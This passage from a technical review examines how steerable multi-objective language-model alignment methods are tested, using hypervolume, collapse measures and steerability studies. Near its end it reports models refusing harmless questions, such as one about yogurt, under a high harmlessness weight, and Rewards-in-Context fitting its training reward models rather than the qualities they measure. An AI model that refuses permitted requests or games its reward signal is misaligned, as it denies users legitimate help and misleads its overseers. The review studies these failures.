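The two products are the areas of the rectangles under each model, and the subtracted term is the area where they overlap. For (10, 1) and (1, 10), the formula gives 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. Training to increase this total moves each model towards the front while keeping the models apart, because overlap lowers the total. Training each model separately on its own weighted sum doesn't penalize overlap, so two models can end up behaving alike even when their weights differ. With five models, the formula adds or subtracts a term for each of the 31 possible combinations of models.

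Mukherjee and colleagues compared HaM with Rewards-in-Context and with separate models trained on fixed weights. They used four sets of objectives and three training set-ups, for twelve comparisons. HaM's front dominated the fronts of both other methods in six comparisons, including all three for harmlessness and humour. In the other six, it dominated only one or neither.

These fronts are hard to interpret as evidence of coverage because each plotted point is one model's average on one cluster of prompts. Some prompts allow a response that is both harmless and funny, and others don't, so five identical models could still produce a spread of points. The scores in the training formula measure how probable the model makes existing responses, with more credit for those that scored well. They aren't rewards for the model's own responses, so a large hypervolume in training doesn't guarantee a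 wide range of rewards in use. Separate plots for the five models are better evidence because they show the models covering different trade-offs.

HaM offers a choice of five models instead of a scale, so monotonicity and calibration don't apply to it. Swapping the labels on any two models wouldn't change the hypervolume.

### When nobody knows the front

Regret against the true front and both generational distances require a reference front, which was available for the imaginary models but isn't for real ones. For the smaller problems in their city simulator, Jiang and colleagues could list every possible allocation of resources, so they could divide the agent's hypervolume by the ideal hypervolume. When a paper on language models reports good coverage of the front, that front usually comes from the methods being compared or from a per-weight baseline.

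A front pooled from the compared methods depends on which methods are compared. If a paper compared only C and D, the pooled front would be (4, 9), (7, 7) and (9, 4), and C's inverted generational distance would be 1.2. Adding A to the comparison would double C's distance to 2.4, although C hadn't changed. If all the compared methods were poor, the best of them could still score a perfect 0.

A method can beat the per-weight baseline simply because the baseline was badly trained, even though each baseline model has only one trade-off to learn. The single model in *Panacea* produced a better front than eleven separately trained ones, and the paper suggests that learning one trade-off helped it with the others. In the question-answering tests by Xie and colleagues, some merged models also beat the baseline. The baseline's hypervolume was 20% to 29% below that of their main merged model on all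 three pairs of objectives.

Part of that gap may come from the number of points on each front, since extra points add area. The baseline's front had only two or three points, while the merged models had nine to eleven. If a tester measured model A only at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, its hypervolume would fall by 25%, from 65 to 49, even though the model had not changed.

Other results from the same tests do suggest poor training. Training on a mixture of rewards produced higher factuality scores than training for factuality alone, which should have produced the highest. Xie and colleagues attribute this to instability, because with a single reward the model drifted from its starting point faster and hit the limit at which training stops early.

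A per-weight baseline is therefore a lower bound on the true front. Its outcomes are attainable, because some model attained them, but better ones may exist. A steerable model that matches the baseline does as well as separate training of that quality. If both fall short of the true front by the same amount, comparing them won't reveal it.

### What a model can produce and what users can get

Even a complete front would leave open whether users can find their way to the outcome they want. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, divide a user's loss into two parts. Let r_best be the value to the user of the best output anyone could make, r_model the value of the best output this model can produce, and r_user the value of what the user gets from it. Then

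r_best − r_user = (r_best − r_model) + (r_model − r_user)

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. The two kinds of regret from the last section divide in the same way if we treat a sweep's outcomes as everything the model can produce. Model B has a steerability gap of 5 and no producibility gap, since it produces every best outcome but under the wrong weight. Model E has a producibility gap of 0.4 and no steerability gap.

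Researchers know neither real users' goals nor the full range of outputs a model can produce. Vafa and colleagues therefore supply the goal. They show a participant an output from a model and allow five attempts at prompting the same model to reproduce it. Because the model has already produced the goal once, the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining distance from the goal is a steerability gap. Other people then judge how close the participant came.

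The main study covered ten image generators, with 277 participants and 554 goal images. Judges said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of comparisons (chance would be 50%). Much of this progress may have been luck. When a language model rewrote each participant's first prompt without seeing the goal or any of the images, the best of its rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement with the same number of tries, and 87% with twenty. Vague prompts don't fully explain the poor results either, since in 54% of cases judges thought the participant's first prompt described the goal better than it described the image it produced.

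A smaller study tested five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each goal was a news headline that the model had rewritten in a particular style. Participants saw the original and the rewrite, and tried to prompt the model to reproduce the rewrite without using words that appeared only in it. Judges were very satisfied with about 18% of the results, but the mean rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, which is close to the middle. The last attempt was closer to the goal than the first in 47% of comparisons, so revising the prompt didn't help on average.

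This is a stricter test than most users would set. A model may have produced the goal by a rare accident, and someone who wanted a livelier headline might be happy with many different ones. Participants also couldn't make the most natural request, because they weren't allowed to use words from the goal. They steered with free text rather than a numbered setting, so the percentages don't apply to weights or target scores.

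The separation does carry over. In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues restricted an image generator to fewer random seeds, the numbers that make each image come out differently. Participants then got closer to their goals, but the model could no longer match images from other generators as closely. In the extreme case, a model with only one output has no steerability gap, just as model D has no menu regret.

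Vafa and colleagues also kept one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and changed only the control. After a first prompt, participants chose between the current image and two suggested variations instead of rewriting their text. The researchers used reinforcement learning to decide how much the suggestions should differ from the current image. The final image was closer to the goal than the first in 55% of cases when participants rewrote their text, and in 74% when they used suggestions. The average improvement was more than twice as large with suggestions. The same automatic similarity score was used to train the suggestions and to measure the results, which may overstate their benefit, although the participants were real people.

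## Whether the control collapses into a few behaviours

Coverage is about which trade-offs the settings reach, and collapse is about how many different behaviours they produce. Papers use the word "collapse" for at least four faults:

- The model ignores the setting, as model D did.
- The control works as a switch with two or three positions, like model C's.
- Intermediate settings mix extreme responses. At 0.5, for example, the model refuses half the time and complies fully the other half.
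- Responses lose variety within each setting, so the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

The mixture of refusals and full answers described in the last section is the hardest to notice. If a refusal scores 10 on harmlessness and a full answer scores 0, a control that produces refusals a quarter of the time at 0.25, half the time at 0.5 and three quarters of the time at 0.75 has average scores of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The control passes any test of whether scores move in the right direction, even though no single response is a compromise.

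A model can also reach an average of 5 by always refusing half of the prompts and always answering the other half. If it switches between answering and refusing at different settings for different prompts, the average over many prompts rises smoothly. This may be sensible if the model refuses the more dangerous prompts first. A tester needs several responses to each prompt at each setting to distinguish this model from one that refuses at random.

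### Five measures on the same sweep

Suppose a tester draws many responses to one prompt at settings of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and scores their harmlessness. A model with a working control averages 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. A model that ignores the setting averages 5 throughout. A switch averages 0 at the first three settings and 10 at the last two. A mixture produces full answers that average 0 and refusals that average 10, and the share of refusals equals the setting. At each setting, scores in the first three models have a standard deviation of 1, as do the scores of the mixture's full answers and those of its refusals. A repeater has the same averages as the working control but gives the same text every time at a given setting.

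| Model | Share of variance due to the setting | Distinct settings | Two peaks at 0.5 | Mutual information (bits) | Different texts in ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working control | 0.93 | 5 | No | 1.55 | 10 |
| Ignores the setting | 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 10 |
| Switch | 0.96 | 2 | No | 0.97 | 10 |
| Mixture | 0.48 | 5 | Yes | 0.48 | 10 |
| Repeater | 1 | 5 | No | 2.32 | 1 |

The first measure compares the variation between settings with the variation within them:

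share = variance of J(w) / (variance of J(w) + average variance within a setting)

For the working control, this share is 12.5 / (12.5 + 1), or 0.93. The measure detects a model that ignores its setting. But it ranks the switch above the working control, because the switch's averages all lie at the ends of the scale. It also gives the repeater a perfect score, because nothing varies within a setting. The mixture's low score of 0.48 is ambiguous, because a gradual but very noisy control would get the same score. The tester should calculate the share separately for each prompt, because pooling the prompts would count the differences between them as variation within a setting and make every control look weaker.

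To count distinct settings, a tester runs a significance test on every pair, corrects for the number of tests, and finds the largest group of settings that all differ from one another. A control that works only as a switch will usually have two. But the count depends on the sample size. With a standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.25 between two averages becomes significant at about 120 responses per setting, and a difference of 0.01 at about 77,000, even before the correction. With enough responses, a control that moves the score by a total of a tenth of a point over eleven settings would count as having eleven distinct settings. The tester should therefore decide beforehand the smallest difference that matters. The tester should also compare the whole distributions of scores, because a test on averages can't distinguish a setting that always compromises from one that produces the two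 extremes equally often.

Two peaks in the scores of individual responses are a sign of a mixture. A quick check is the bimodality coefficient,

b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided the scores are and kurtosis how heavy their tails are. The coefficient is 0.33 for a bell curve, 0.56 for scores spread evenly over a range, and 1 for scores that take only two values. Values above 0.56 suggest two peaks, but a single peak with a long tail can also reach 0.56. Hartigan's dip test avoids this problem by measuring how far the scores are from the nearest distribution with one peak.

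Neither test can separate two kinds of response whose scores lie close together. If the two kinds are equally common and their scores form bell curves of the same width, the curves merge into one peak whenever their averages are within two standard deviations of each other. Conversely, scores from a classifier that nearly always returns a probability close to 0 or 1 will form two peaks even if the responses change gradually, so someone should read a sample of responses from the middle settings.

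Mutual information measures how much the setting reveals about the response:

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

H(Y) is the entropy of the responses, or the uncertainty about what kind of response will come. H(Y | W) is the uncertainty that remains once the setting is known. For the table, the responses fall into five kinds by score, with boundaries halfway between the working control's averages. A setting that fully determined the kind of response would give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The working control gives 1.55 because the scores at neighbouring settings overlap. The switch gives 0.97, just under the one bit needed to distinguish two equally common positions.

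Mutual information also favours the repeater, and it ignores order. If the working control ran backwards, it would still score 1.55 bits. Small samples also inflate the score. With ten responses per setting, a model that ignored the setting but produced all five kinds of response would appear to score about 0.23 bits. Shuffling the settings among the responses and recalculating shows how much of the score is due to chance.

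A tester can detect the repeater only by measuring the diversity of responses within a setting. The tester can count different texts, as in the table, or average the dissimilarity between pairs of responses to the same prompt at the same setting. High diversity isn't always good. At 0.5 the mixture may well be more diverse than the working control, because a refusal and a full answer differ more than two partial answers do. Ten rewordings of one opinion also count as ten texts, so the tester has to decide whether the wording or the opinion should vary.

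### High mutual information with the wrong behaviour

*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested mutual information against actual success in models that control a robot arm by following written instructions. The robot started on one task, such as opening a drawer, and was then given an instruction for a different one. The three models succeeded at over 90% of tasks when they had one instruction from start to finish, but at only about 25%, 30% and 40% after a switch.

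Running every switch to completion is slow, so Chen and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between the action A and the instruction L in a given situation s:

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L)

This measure requires only a sample of the actions the model would take next under each instruction. Its correlation with success after a switch was 0.74 across different models and training sets, and above 0.9 among variants of a single model.

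In theory, near-zero mutual information between instructions and actions rules out a working control, but high mutual information doesn't prove that one exists. Two instructions must change the robot's actions by some minimum amount to produce different tasks. If switching between two equally likely instructions moves at least a fraction ε of the probability from some actions to others, the mutual information is at least ε²/2 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

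Chen and colleagues found two kinds of case in which the value was high but the robot's behaviour was wrong. In some cases, different instructions led the robot to take different actions, all of them wrong. In others, the instruction made the robot take a wrong action very consistently. A language model could fail in the same way if a formality setting changed the length of its answers but not their formality.

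They suggest dividing the mutual information by H(A | S = s), which gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the instruction removes. This corrects for situations in which the robot's actions vary a lot anyway, but it still doesn't check whether the actions are right. In the sweep above, the working control, the same control run backwards and the switch all have a corrected value of 0.67. Mutual information is a useful quick first check for a control that does nothing, but any control that passes still needs a test of direction.

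### How training produces these faults

Chen and colleagues trace the ignored instructions to the training data. Each demonstration usually covers one task under a single instruction. Soon after it starts, the scene shows which task is under way, so the model can learn to copy the right movements without using the instruction. Chen and colleagues added examples in which the same situation called for different actions under different instructions. On a real robot, this more than doubled the success rate after a switch of instruction, compared with training on ordinary demonstrations alone.

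A language model can learn the same shortcut if its training prompts reveal the setting, for instance if every risky question comes with a high harmlessness weight. MO-ODPO, the method by Gupta and colleagues, avoids this by drawing random weights independently of each prompt and writing them in front of it. But the results depend on which weights it draws most often.

Gupta and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights that sum to 1. It has a parameter α. With two objectives, the probability density at a weight w is proportional to (w(1 − w))^(α − 1), which produces the following shares:

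| α | Weights within 0.1 of either end | Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2 with different values of α and plotted the average rewards at eleven weights. For helpfulness against harmlessness, a model trained with a low α could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two, and a higher α made it more steerable. For summaries, where the objectives were overall quality and factual consistency with the source, a high α made the results collapse around one point. The best values were 1.0 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second. Lee and colleagues likewise found that sampling near the centre suited one pair of objectives but collapsed the front for another.

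Gupta and colleagues don't explain why the two tasks differ. One possible reason is that a pair of responses trains the model to use the weights only if changing the weights changes which response is preferred. Suppose one response scores 0.8 and 0.5 on the two objectives, and another scores 0.5 and 0.7. The first has the higher weighted sum whenever the weight on the first objective is above 0.4. If nearly all the sampled weights on that objective are above 0.4, the first response is preferred almost every time, and the model can learn to produce it without using the weights. How often this happens depends on the rewards and on the responses the model generates, so the best α could differ between tasks.

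A switch or a single point is visible in the plots because the averages bunch together. A mixture isn't, because its averages would be evenly spaced along the front. Gupta and colleagues take even spacing as a sign of good steerability, but confirming that would require the scores of individual responses. They print responses to a question about using a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. A comparison model trained by reinforcement learning gives advice on a fake résumé at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and flatly refuses at 0.2. At the same weights, MO-ODPO gives a warning that lists the risks and a refusal that mentions fines and prison. These examples include one response per model at each of two weights, so they don't show what happens in between.

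A narrow front can also be a sign of unfinished training. On the summarization task, MO-ODPO's front was narrow after one pass through the training data and spread out considerably with more passes. Rewards-in-Context, which writes target scores into the prompt, had a well-spread front early on but stopped improving.

Another way to prevent collapse is to make the setting harder to ignore. Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 method from Wang and colleagues, gives the model some separate parameters for each objective and mixes them in proportion to the user's weights. Each new setting therefore changes the parameters themselves, whereas a model that only reads the weights can learn to disregard them. The method draws the weights at random during training, as MO-ODPO does. According to Gupta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues showed that also putting the weights in the prompt can improve steerability.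 Lee and colleagues report that the prompt-only version was particularly sensitive to the distribution of weights and became more steerable as that distribution narrowed. The drawback of mixing parameters is that the system has to do it again for every request with new weights.

Even a perfectly trained model can switch abruptly between behaviours as the weight changes. As the last section showed, when a prompt allows only two extreme responses, almost all the mixing between them can occur at weights within a few hundredths of 0.5. This also happens with the settings Gupta and colleagues used, with rewards from about 0 to 1 and a penalty strength β of 0.01. If the two responses have rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the weight changes in steps of 0.1, the ideal model jumps from one response to the other, mixing them only at 0.5. If the prompt also allows a compromise with rewards of (0.7,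 0.7), that compromise is best at every weight between 0.3 and 0.7, so the ideal control has three positions.

### Narrow defaults and lost steering

The penalty also explains why responses lose variety within a setting. Suppose two answers are equally common before training and their weighted rewards are 0.55 and 0.50. With β at 0.01, training makes the first answer about 148 (e⁵) times as common as the second. If the two answers express different opinions, the less favoured opinion almost disappears. A study from October 2026 tested whether users can still get that opinion by asking for it.

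*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss. In default collapse, a model nearly always takes one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. In steerability loss, it no longer adopts another perspective when told to. A model with default collapse could still be steerable.

They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained twelve copies of each model, one towards each end of each dimension. The tests used 1,536 other questions, more than half of them about work and family, which the training questions did not cover.

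To measure steerability, Dierking and colleagues ask the model each question twice, instructing it to answer from one perspective and then from the other. A question counts as steerable only if the model prefers the requested answer both times. This is a good design because a model that always chose the same side would score 0, whereas a simple average would give it 50% for following half of the instructions. To reduce the effect of answer order, they present the options in both orders and average the probabilities.

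All three models started out highly steerable. Supervised training, which shows the model the desired answers, made the favoured side the default on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell as training went on, and for Llama 3.1 it ended near zero. When steering failed, the model gave the favoured answer whichever perspective the prompt requested. Two other training methods, each tested on one model, also reduced steerability, more so when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weaker.

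Two details suggest that the multiple-choice results overstate the loss. Steerability declined later in free text than in multiple choice, and some versions that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it. The multiple-choice measure also compares only the probabilities of the two answer letters. In three of the supervised runs, the combined probability of both letters fell close to zero, so it was comparing two answers the model would almost never have given. Each configuration is a single training run, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

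To find out whether the models couldn't follow the instruction or could but didn't, Dierking and colleagues asked them which of the two answers expressed a given perspective. The models' ability to recognise the right answer declined at about the same rate as steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. The researchers then briefly trained the final Llama 3.1 versions on recognition questions alone. On test questions, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default responses stayed largely the same. Some of this recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts. Still, a model can regain its steerability while its default responses stay narrow, so testing the diversity of those responses isn't a substitute for testing the control.

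Their other remedy, stance-distribution matching, widens the model's default range of stances. The developer chooses how often each stance should appear, for example an even split. During training, a second model rates the stance of each response on a seven-point scale, and a penalty grows as the mix departs from the target. In theory, the exact penalty changes how often each perspective appears but not the relative frequency of responses within a perspective. In two small experiments, the method moved the stances on one dimension closer to the target while the model learned to favour one side of another dimension.

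The practical version pools the stances over all relevant prompts, so a model could meet the target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Someone who asked the same question ten times might then get the same opinion every time. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

### When a few behaviours are enough

A control with few distinct behaviours can be correct. If two objectives barely conflict, one answer may be best at almost every weight, as with the helpfulness and correctness ratings that Tsoi and Dönmez studied. The three-position control above is also exactly right for its prompt. Counting distinct settings can't separate these cases from a fault, because it doesn't measure how much the missing behaviours would have improved the results.

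The per-weight baseline can help show whether the steerable model has collapsed. If models trained separately at 0.3 and 0.7 also behave alike, there may be no better behaviour for a steerable model that acts the same at both settings to learn. If the separate models differ and each earns more weighted reward at its own setting than the steerable model does, the steerable model has collapsed, and the difference in reward is what the user loses. The baseline can have the same problem, since a strong penalty or too little training can keep all of the separate models close to where they started.

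The results also depend on the choice of prompts. A harmlessness weight should not affect the response to a request to convert miles to kilometres. If only a tenth of the test prompts involve a conflict, a control that works perfectly on those prompts will move the overall average only a tenth as far as it moves the average on those prompts. A tester can use the baseline to identify the prompts whose best response changes with the weights, and report the collapse measures for them separately. Choosing them with the steerable model itself would leave out the prompts on which it had collapsed.

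The objection applies only to preference weights. If a user requests a value of 3 and then a value of 7, and both are attainable, a model that returns 5 each time has failed at least one request. The objection also does not justify the failures that Dierking and colleagues measured, because every question came with an answer for each perspective and the prompt specified which perspective to take.

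## How multi-objective alignment papers test their controls

Most papers on multi-objective alignment report much the same experiment. They generate responses to a set of prompts at about eleven pairs of objective weights, score the responses with reward models, and plot the average scores as a Pareto front. They differ in what they calculate from those averages, and that determines which of the four requirements their evidence addresses.

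The table covers ten controls, from Rewarded Soups in 2023 to LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras (2026) introduced in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Newer papers mainly use the older methods as baselines, so four rows describe a newer paper's test of an older method. MOC is the method from *One Model for All*. The number of objectives is in brackets.

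| Control | Tested by | What the user's weights do | Settings (objectives) | Scorer | Measures | Requirements addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups (2023) | He and colleagues | Average the specialists' parameters | 11 (2) | Training reward models | Rank correlation, hypervolume, mean distance between outcomes | Direction, coverage, partly collapse |
| Rewards-in-Context (2024) | Lee and colleagues | Choose target scores for the prompt | 11 (2), 13 (3) | Training reward models, then new ones | Hypervolume, inner product, minimum weighted reward, preference gap | Coverage, partly calibration |
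| Panacea (2024) | Zhong and colleagues | Scale parts of the model's parameters | 11 (2), 21 (3), 56 (4), 126 (5), 715 (10) | Training reward models, or fit to existing text | Hypervolume, inner product, sparsity, spacing | Coverage, partly calibration |
| MOD (2024) | *MATO* | Weight the specialists' votes on each token | 6 (2) | Training reward models | Plotted front | Coverage, by eye |
| Bone Soups (2025) | Xie and colleagues | Average the specialists' parameters | 11 (2), 66 (3) | Reward models | Pairwise order, hypervolume, inner product, sparsity, spacing, non-dominated settings | Direction, coverage, partly calibration |
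| MO-ODPO (2025) | Lee and colleagues | Appear in the prompt | 11 (2) | Training reward models | Plotted fronts | Coverage and collapse, by eye |
| MOC (2026) | He and colleagues | Appear in the prompt and act as target scores | 11 (2), more objectives in appendices | Training reward models | Rank correlation, hypervolume, mean distance between outcomes | Direction, coverage, partly collapse |
| MATO (2026) | *MATO* | Weight the votes of one model under several prompts | 6 (2) | Reward models not used to build it | Plotted front | Coverage, by eye |
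| MAESTRO (2026) | Lee and colleagues | Appear in the prompt | 11 (2), 13 (3) | Training reward models, then new ones | Hypervolume, inner product, minimum weighted reward, preference gap | Coverage, partly calibration |
| LambdaMix (2026) | Karouzos and Aletras | Mix small sets of added parameters | 11 (2) | Training rewards, some of them fixed rules | Hypervolume, inner product, non-dominated outcomes, span, reversals | Direction, coverage, collapse, partly calibration |

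"Partly calibration" refers to measures of weighted reward, such as the inner product score, which rise when a model follows the weights but also when its answers improve in general. The table includes no measure of regret.

Rewards-in-Context converts the weights a user enters into target scores, which go in the prompt. An error could come from the conversion or from the model's failure to reach the targets, and testing a range of weights doesn't show which.

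### Order measured by angle

Only three papers in the table quantify direction. He et al. convert each pair of average rewards into an angle, measured from a fixed reference point, and use Kendall's rank correlation to check whether the angles are in the same order as the weights. MOC scored 1 on both pairs of objectives. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 for humour against helpfulness, meaning six of the 55 pairs of settings were in the wrong order.

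An angle reflects the balance between two rewards, not their size. Suppose the reference point is (0, 0), a weight of 0.5 on the first objective produces (5, 5), and a weight of 0.6 produces (4, 3). The balance has shifted towards the first objective, so the pair counts as correct, but both rewards have fallen. A perfect score on this measure therefore doesn't show that raising an objective's weight never lowers its reward.

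The separately trained models also scored 1 on both pairs, but He and colleagues trained them at only five weights. Five outcomes in random order have a 1 in 120 chance of being perfectly ordered, compared with about 1 in 40 million for MOC's eleven, so a score of 1 is much stronger evidence for MOC than for the separately trained models.

MOC's main sweep uses the same eleven weights as its training, so a model that had memorised eleven behaviours would pass. To rule this out, He and colleagues tried four random sets of weights that were not used in training. The rewards still followed the weights, and MOC outperformed Rewards-in-Context in most cases. This test is more informative than the main sweep for a user who wants to enter a weight outside the original eleven, such as 0.73.

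### Panacea's four metrics and its theorem

Panacea builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original parameters and learns a small correction for each layer. The correction is a sum of simple components. In Panacea, all objectives share eight components, and each objective also has its own, which the system multiplies by a learned scale and the user's weight for that objective. The user's weights therefore change the model's parameters instead of its prompt.

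Zhong and colleagues report four metrics: hypervolume and the inner product score, where higher is better, and sparsity and spacing, where lower is better. These are the results for helpfulness against harmlessness, with reinforcement learning:

| Metric | Rewarded Soups, Llama 1 | Panacea, Llama 1 | Rewarded Soups, Llama 2 | Panacea, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 517 | 915 | 519 | 840 |
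| Inner product | 11.3 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| Sparsity | 7,393 | 2,759 | 890 | 5,333 |
| Spacing | 330 | 207 | 90 | 276 |

With Llama 1, Panacea does better on all four metrics. With Llama 2, it has a much larger hypervolume but worse sparsity and spacing, probably because a wider front has larger gaps. Only the inner product uses the setting that produced each outcome, and none of the metrics tests whether changing a setting moves the outcome in the intended direction.

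The results table also mixes very different kinds of scores. For models trained by reinforcement learning, reward models scored the responses. For models trained on pairs of responses, Zhong and colleagues measured how often training had favoured the better response. In the chat experiments, which had three to ten objectives such as humour and formality, they measured how well each model predicted existing responses written in each style. They matched the measure to the training method because reward models weren't always available.

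The main result, a front over ten objectives, therefore doesn't come from scoring text the model wrote. A model that predicts humorous text well will probably write it too, but the two effects may differ in size.

The ten-objective sweep has 715 settings, but the weights move in steps of 0.25, so no setting gives weight to more than four objectives. With five objectives and steps of 0.2, only one of the 126 settings gives weight to all five.

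According to the theorem, Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front, for almost every preference. This assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum at every weight. Zhong and colleagues describe these assumptions as easy to satisfy. Yet the one about training is close to what a tester is trying to find out, because a model that reaches the maximum at every weight is already calibrated. The theorem adds only that the model's outcomes make up the front. It takes experiments to determine whether eight shared components and one for each objective are enough, and whether training finds the maximum. The most relevant evidence is that Panacea beat eleven separately trained models, which Zhong and colleagues used for comparison because they couldn't know the true front.

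The word "almost" in "almost every preference" also matters, because training maximises an average over all weights and any single weight contributes nothing to that average. But a whole stretch of the front can be best at only one weight. In the earlier example, every mixture of refusals and full answers was best only at a weight of 0.5, so a model could return the best outcome at every other weight and still miss all of those mixtures.

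Zhong and colleagues also tested Panacea at a setting outside the permitted range, a test few other controls have faced. When they multiplied the preference weights by 8, the responses still suited the requested balance, while Rewarded Soups produced unreadable text under a comparable change. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know which weights they want, and suggest trying several, since switching takes almost no effort.

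### From a plotted front to "steerability"

MATO requires no training. At each token, it runs one model once for each objective, with an instruction such as "use concise language" in the prompt. It then combines the resulting probabilities according to the user's weights, much as MOD combines specialists.

*MATO* tests steerability by plotting average helpfulness and humour at six settings. It describes the trained methods as having "smooth and well-distributed Pareto fronts, indicating good steerability", and MATO's front as better than that of any other training-free method. The main text gives no score for how closely the outcomes follow the weights.

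The shape of a front doesn't show whether each weight produced the outcome it should have. Six outcomes can be matched with six weights in 720 ways, and all 720 produce the same front. Only one of these matchings puts the outcomes in the right order, and another exactly reverses it. A wide spread does show that the control has some effect, since a model that ignored the weights would produce outcomes that differed only by chance. This rules out the simplest form of collapse, but it doesn't show that the control works in the right direction or is well calibrated.

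A badly spread front is also uncertain evidence of poor steerability. The methods in *MATO* that simply put the weights in the prompt had badly spread fronts but generally earned higher rewards than the trained methods. If one of their outcomes beats every outcome on a smooth front, it is better for every user, whatever their weights. The complaint would then be that the control adds little, which a tester could check by comparing the control with the best single setting.

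Labels matter even more for MATO than for most methods because it changes the user's weights while it writes. It keeps a running estimate, R̂, of how well the text so far satisfies each objective, based on how much more probable the text is with that objective's instruction than without it. It then replaces each weight w with

w* ∝ w × exp(−R̂/τ)

and rescales so that the weights sum to 1. The constant τ is 1 in the experiments. An objective that is ahead loses weight, which stops the model from neglecting the others.

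Suppose a user sets the weights of two objectives to 0.8 and 0.2. If the first objective gets ahead by 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), the adjusted weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The objective with the higher weight will often get ahead, so the adjustment could pull intermediate settings towards an even balance. It has no effect when the weights are 1 and 0, because a weight of 0 stays at 0. The main text illustrates the adjustment with a user who wants equal weights. At that setting, a system that follows the user looks the same as one that always balances the objectives. An appendix adds cases with other weights.

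*MATO* also has a much larger experiment, with 945 questions. Each question comes with four preferences from a set of 107, and GPT-4o scores the response on each one. MATO does best on both the average and the lowest of the four scores. But the four preferences always have equal weight, so the experiment tests how well MATO serves several preferences at once and doesn't test the control.

### MAESTRO and the worst-served user

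An average over settings can hide a few users whom the model serves badly, so Lee and colleagues report the minimum weighted reward, the lowest value of w·J(w) in the sweep. They also report hypervolume, the inner product score and the preference gap described earlier. The highest weighted reward is the minimum plus the gap. Their main sweeps use eleven settings and five random seeds, and their results include averages for harmlessness against helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of mostly risky questions.

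| Method | Minimum weighted reward | Preference gap | Highest weighted reward | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 2.032 | 2.325 | 0.976 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 2.003 | 2.410 | 1.124 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.024 | 2.162 | 2.186 | 0.828 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 1.245 | 1.560 | 0.766 |
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.161 | 1.921 | 1.320 |

MAESTRO's worst setting scores much higher than any other method's worst setting, and the gap between its best and worst settings is the smallest. But more than half of its advantage over Bone Soups on this gap comes from its best setting scoring 0.49 lower than Bone Soups' best. Users with extreme preferences may therefore be better off with a specialist. MAESTRO still has the highest average weighted reward.

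The result on the minimum is partly expected, because MAESTRO's training concentrates on the weights where the model currently performs worst. None of the other methods targets this measure.

A model that ignores the preference can still have a small gap, so Lee and colleagues read the gap together with the minimum and the front. The gap and the minimum can mislead even when read together. For example, the imaginary models A and D both have a minimum of 7, and D has the smaller gap although it ignores its setting. Only the front or the inner product score shows that A is better.

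On the summarisation task, Rewards-in-Context had the smallest gap, 1.32, but this is misleading because the gap was small mainly because no setting did very well. Its inner product score was only 0.33, about half of Panacea's 0.67. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on this task, 1.478, but this is effectively a tie with Bone Soups' 1.470, given a standard deviation of 0.11 between MAESTRO's runs.

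Lee and colleagues tested whether MAESTRO's choice of training weights matters by training the same model with three fixed distributions, one favouring extreme weights, one favouring balanced weights and one treating all weights equally. The balanced distribution suited one pair of objectives but not the other, while MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. Because everything else stayed the same, this is better evidence for the adaptive sampling than the comparison with other methods, which differ from MAESTRO in many other ways. However, the results are plotted fronts, so they mostly concern coverage.

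### The same responses under a new judge

In the paper's most informative test, Lee and colleagues scored every method's existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that had played no part in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but on both datasets the Pareto front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted particular reward models rather than the qualities those models are meant to measure. This is plausible because the method learns to reproduce text that received given scores from those models. If so, a user who asked for more helpfulness would get more of whatever one reward model scored highly.

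The new scores also revealed a fault in every method. On HH-RLHF, a dataset with many harmless questions, a high weight on harmlessness made the models refuse questions like one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, so the control had seemed to work as intended. The new reward model gave them low scores, and both new scores fell for every method at the harmless end of the sweep. BeaverTails gives a cleaner comparison because refusing is often the right response to its questions.

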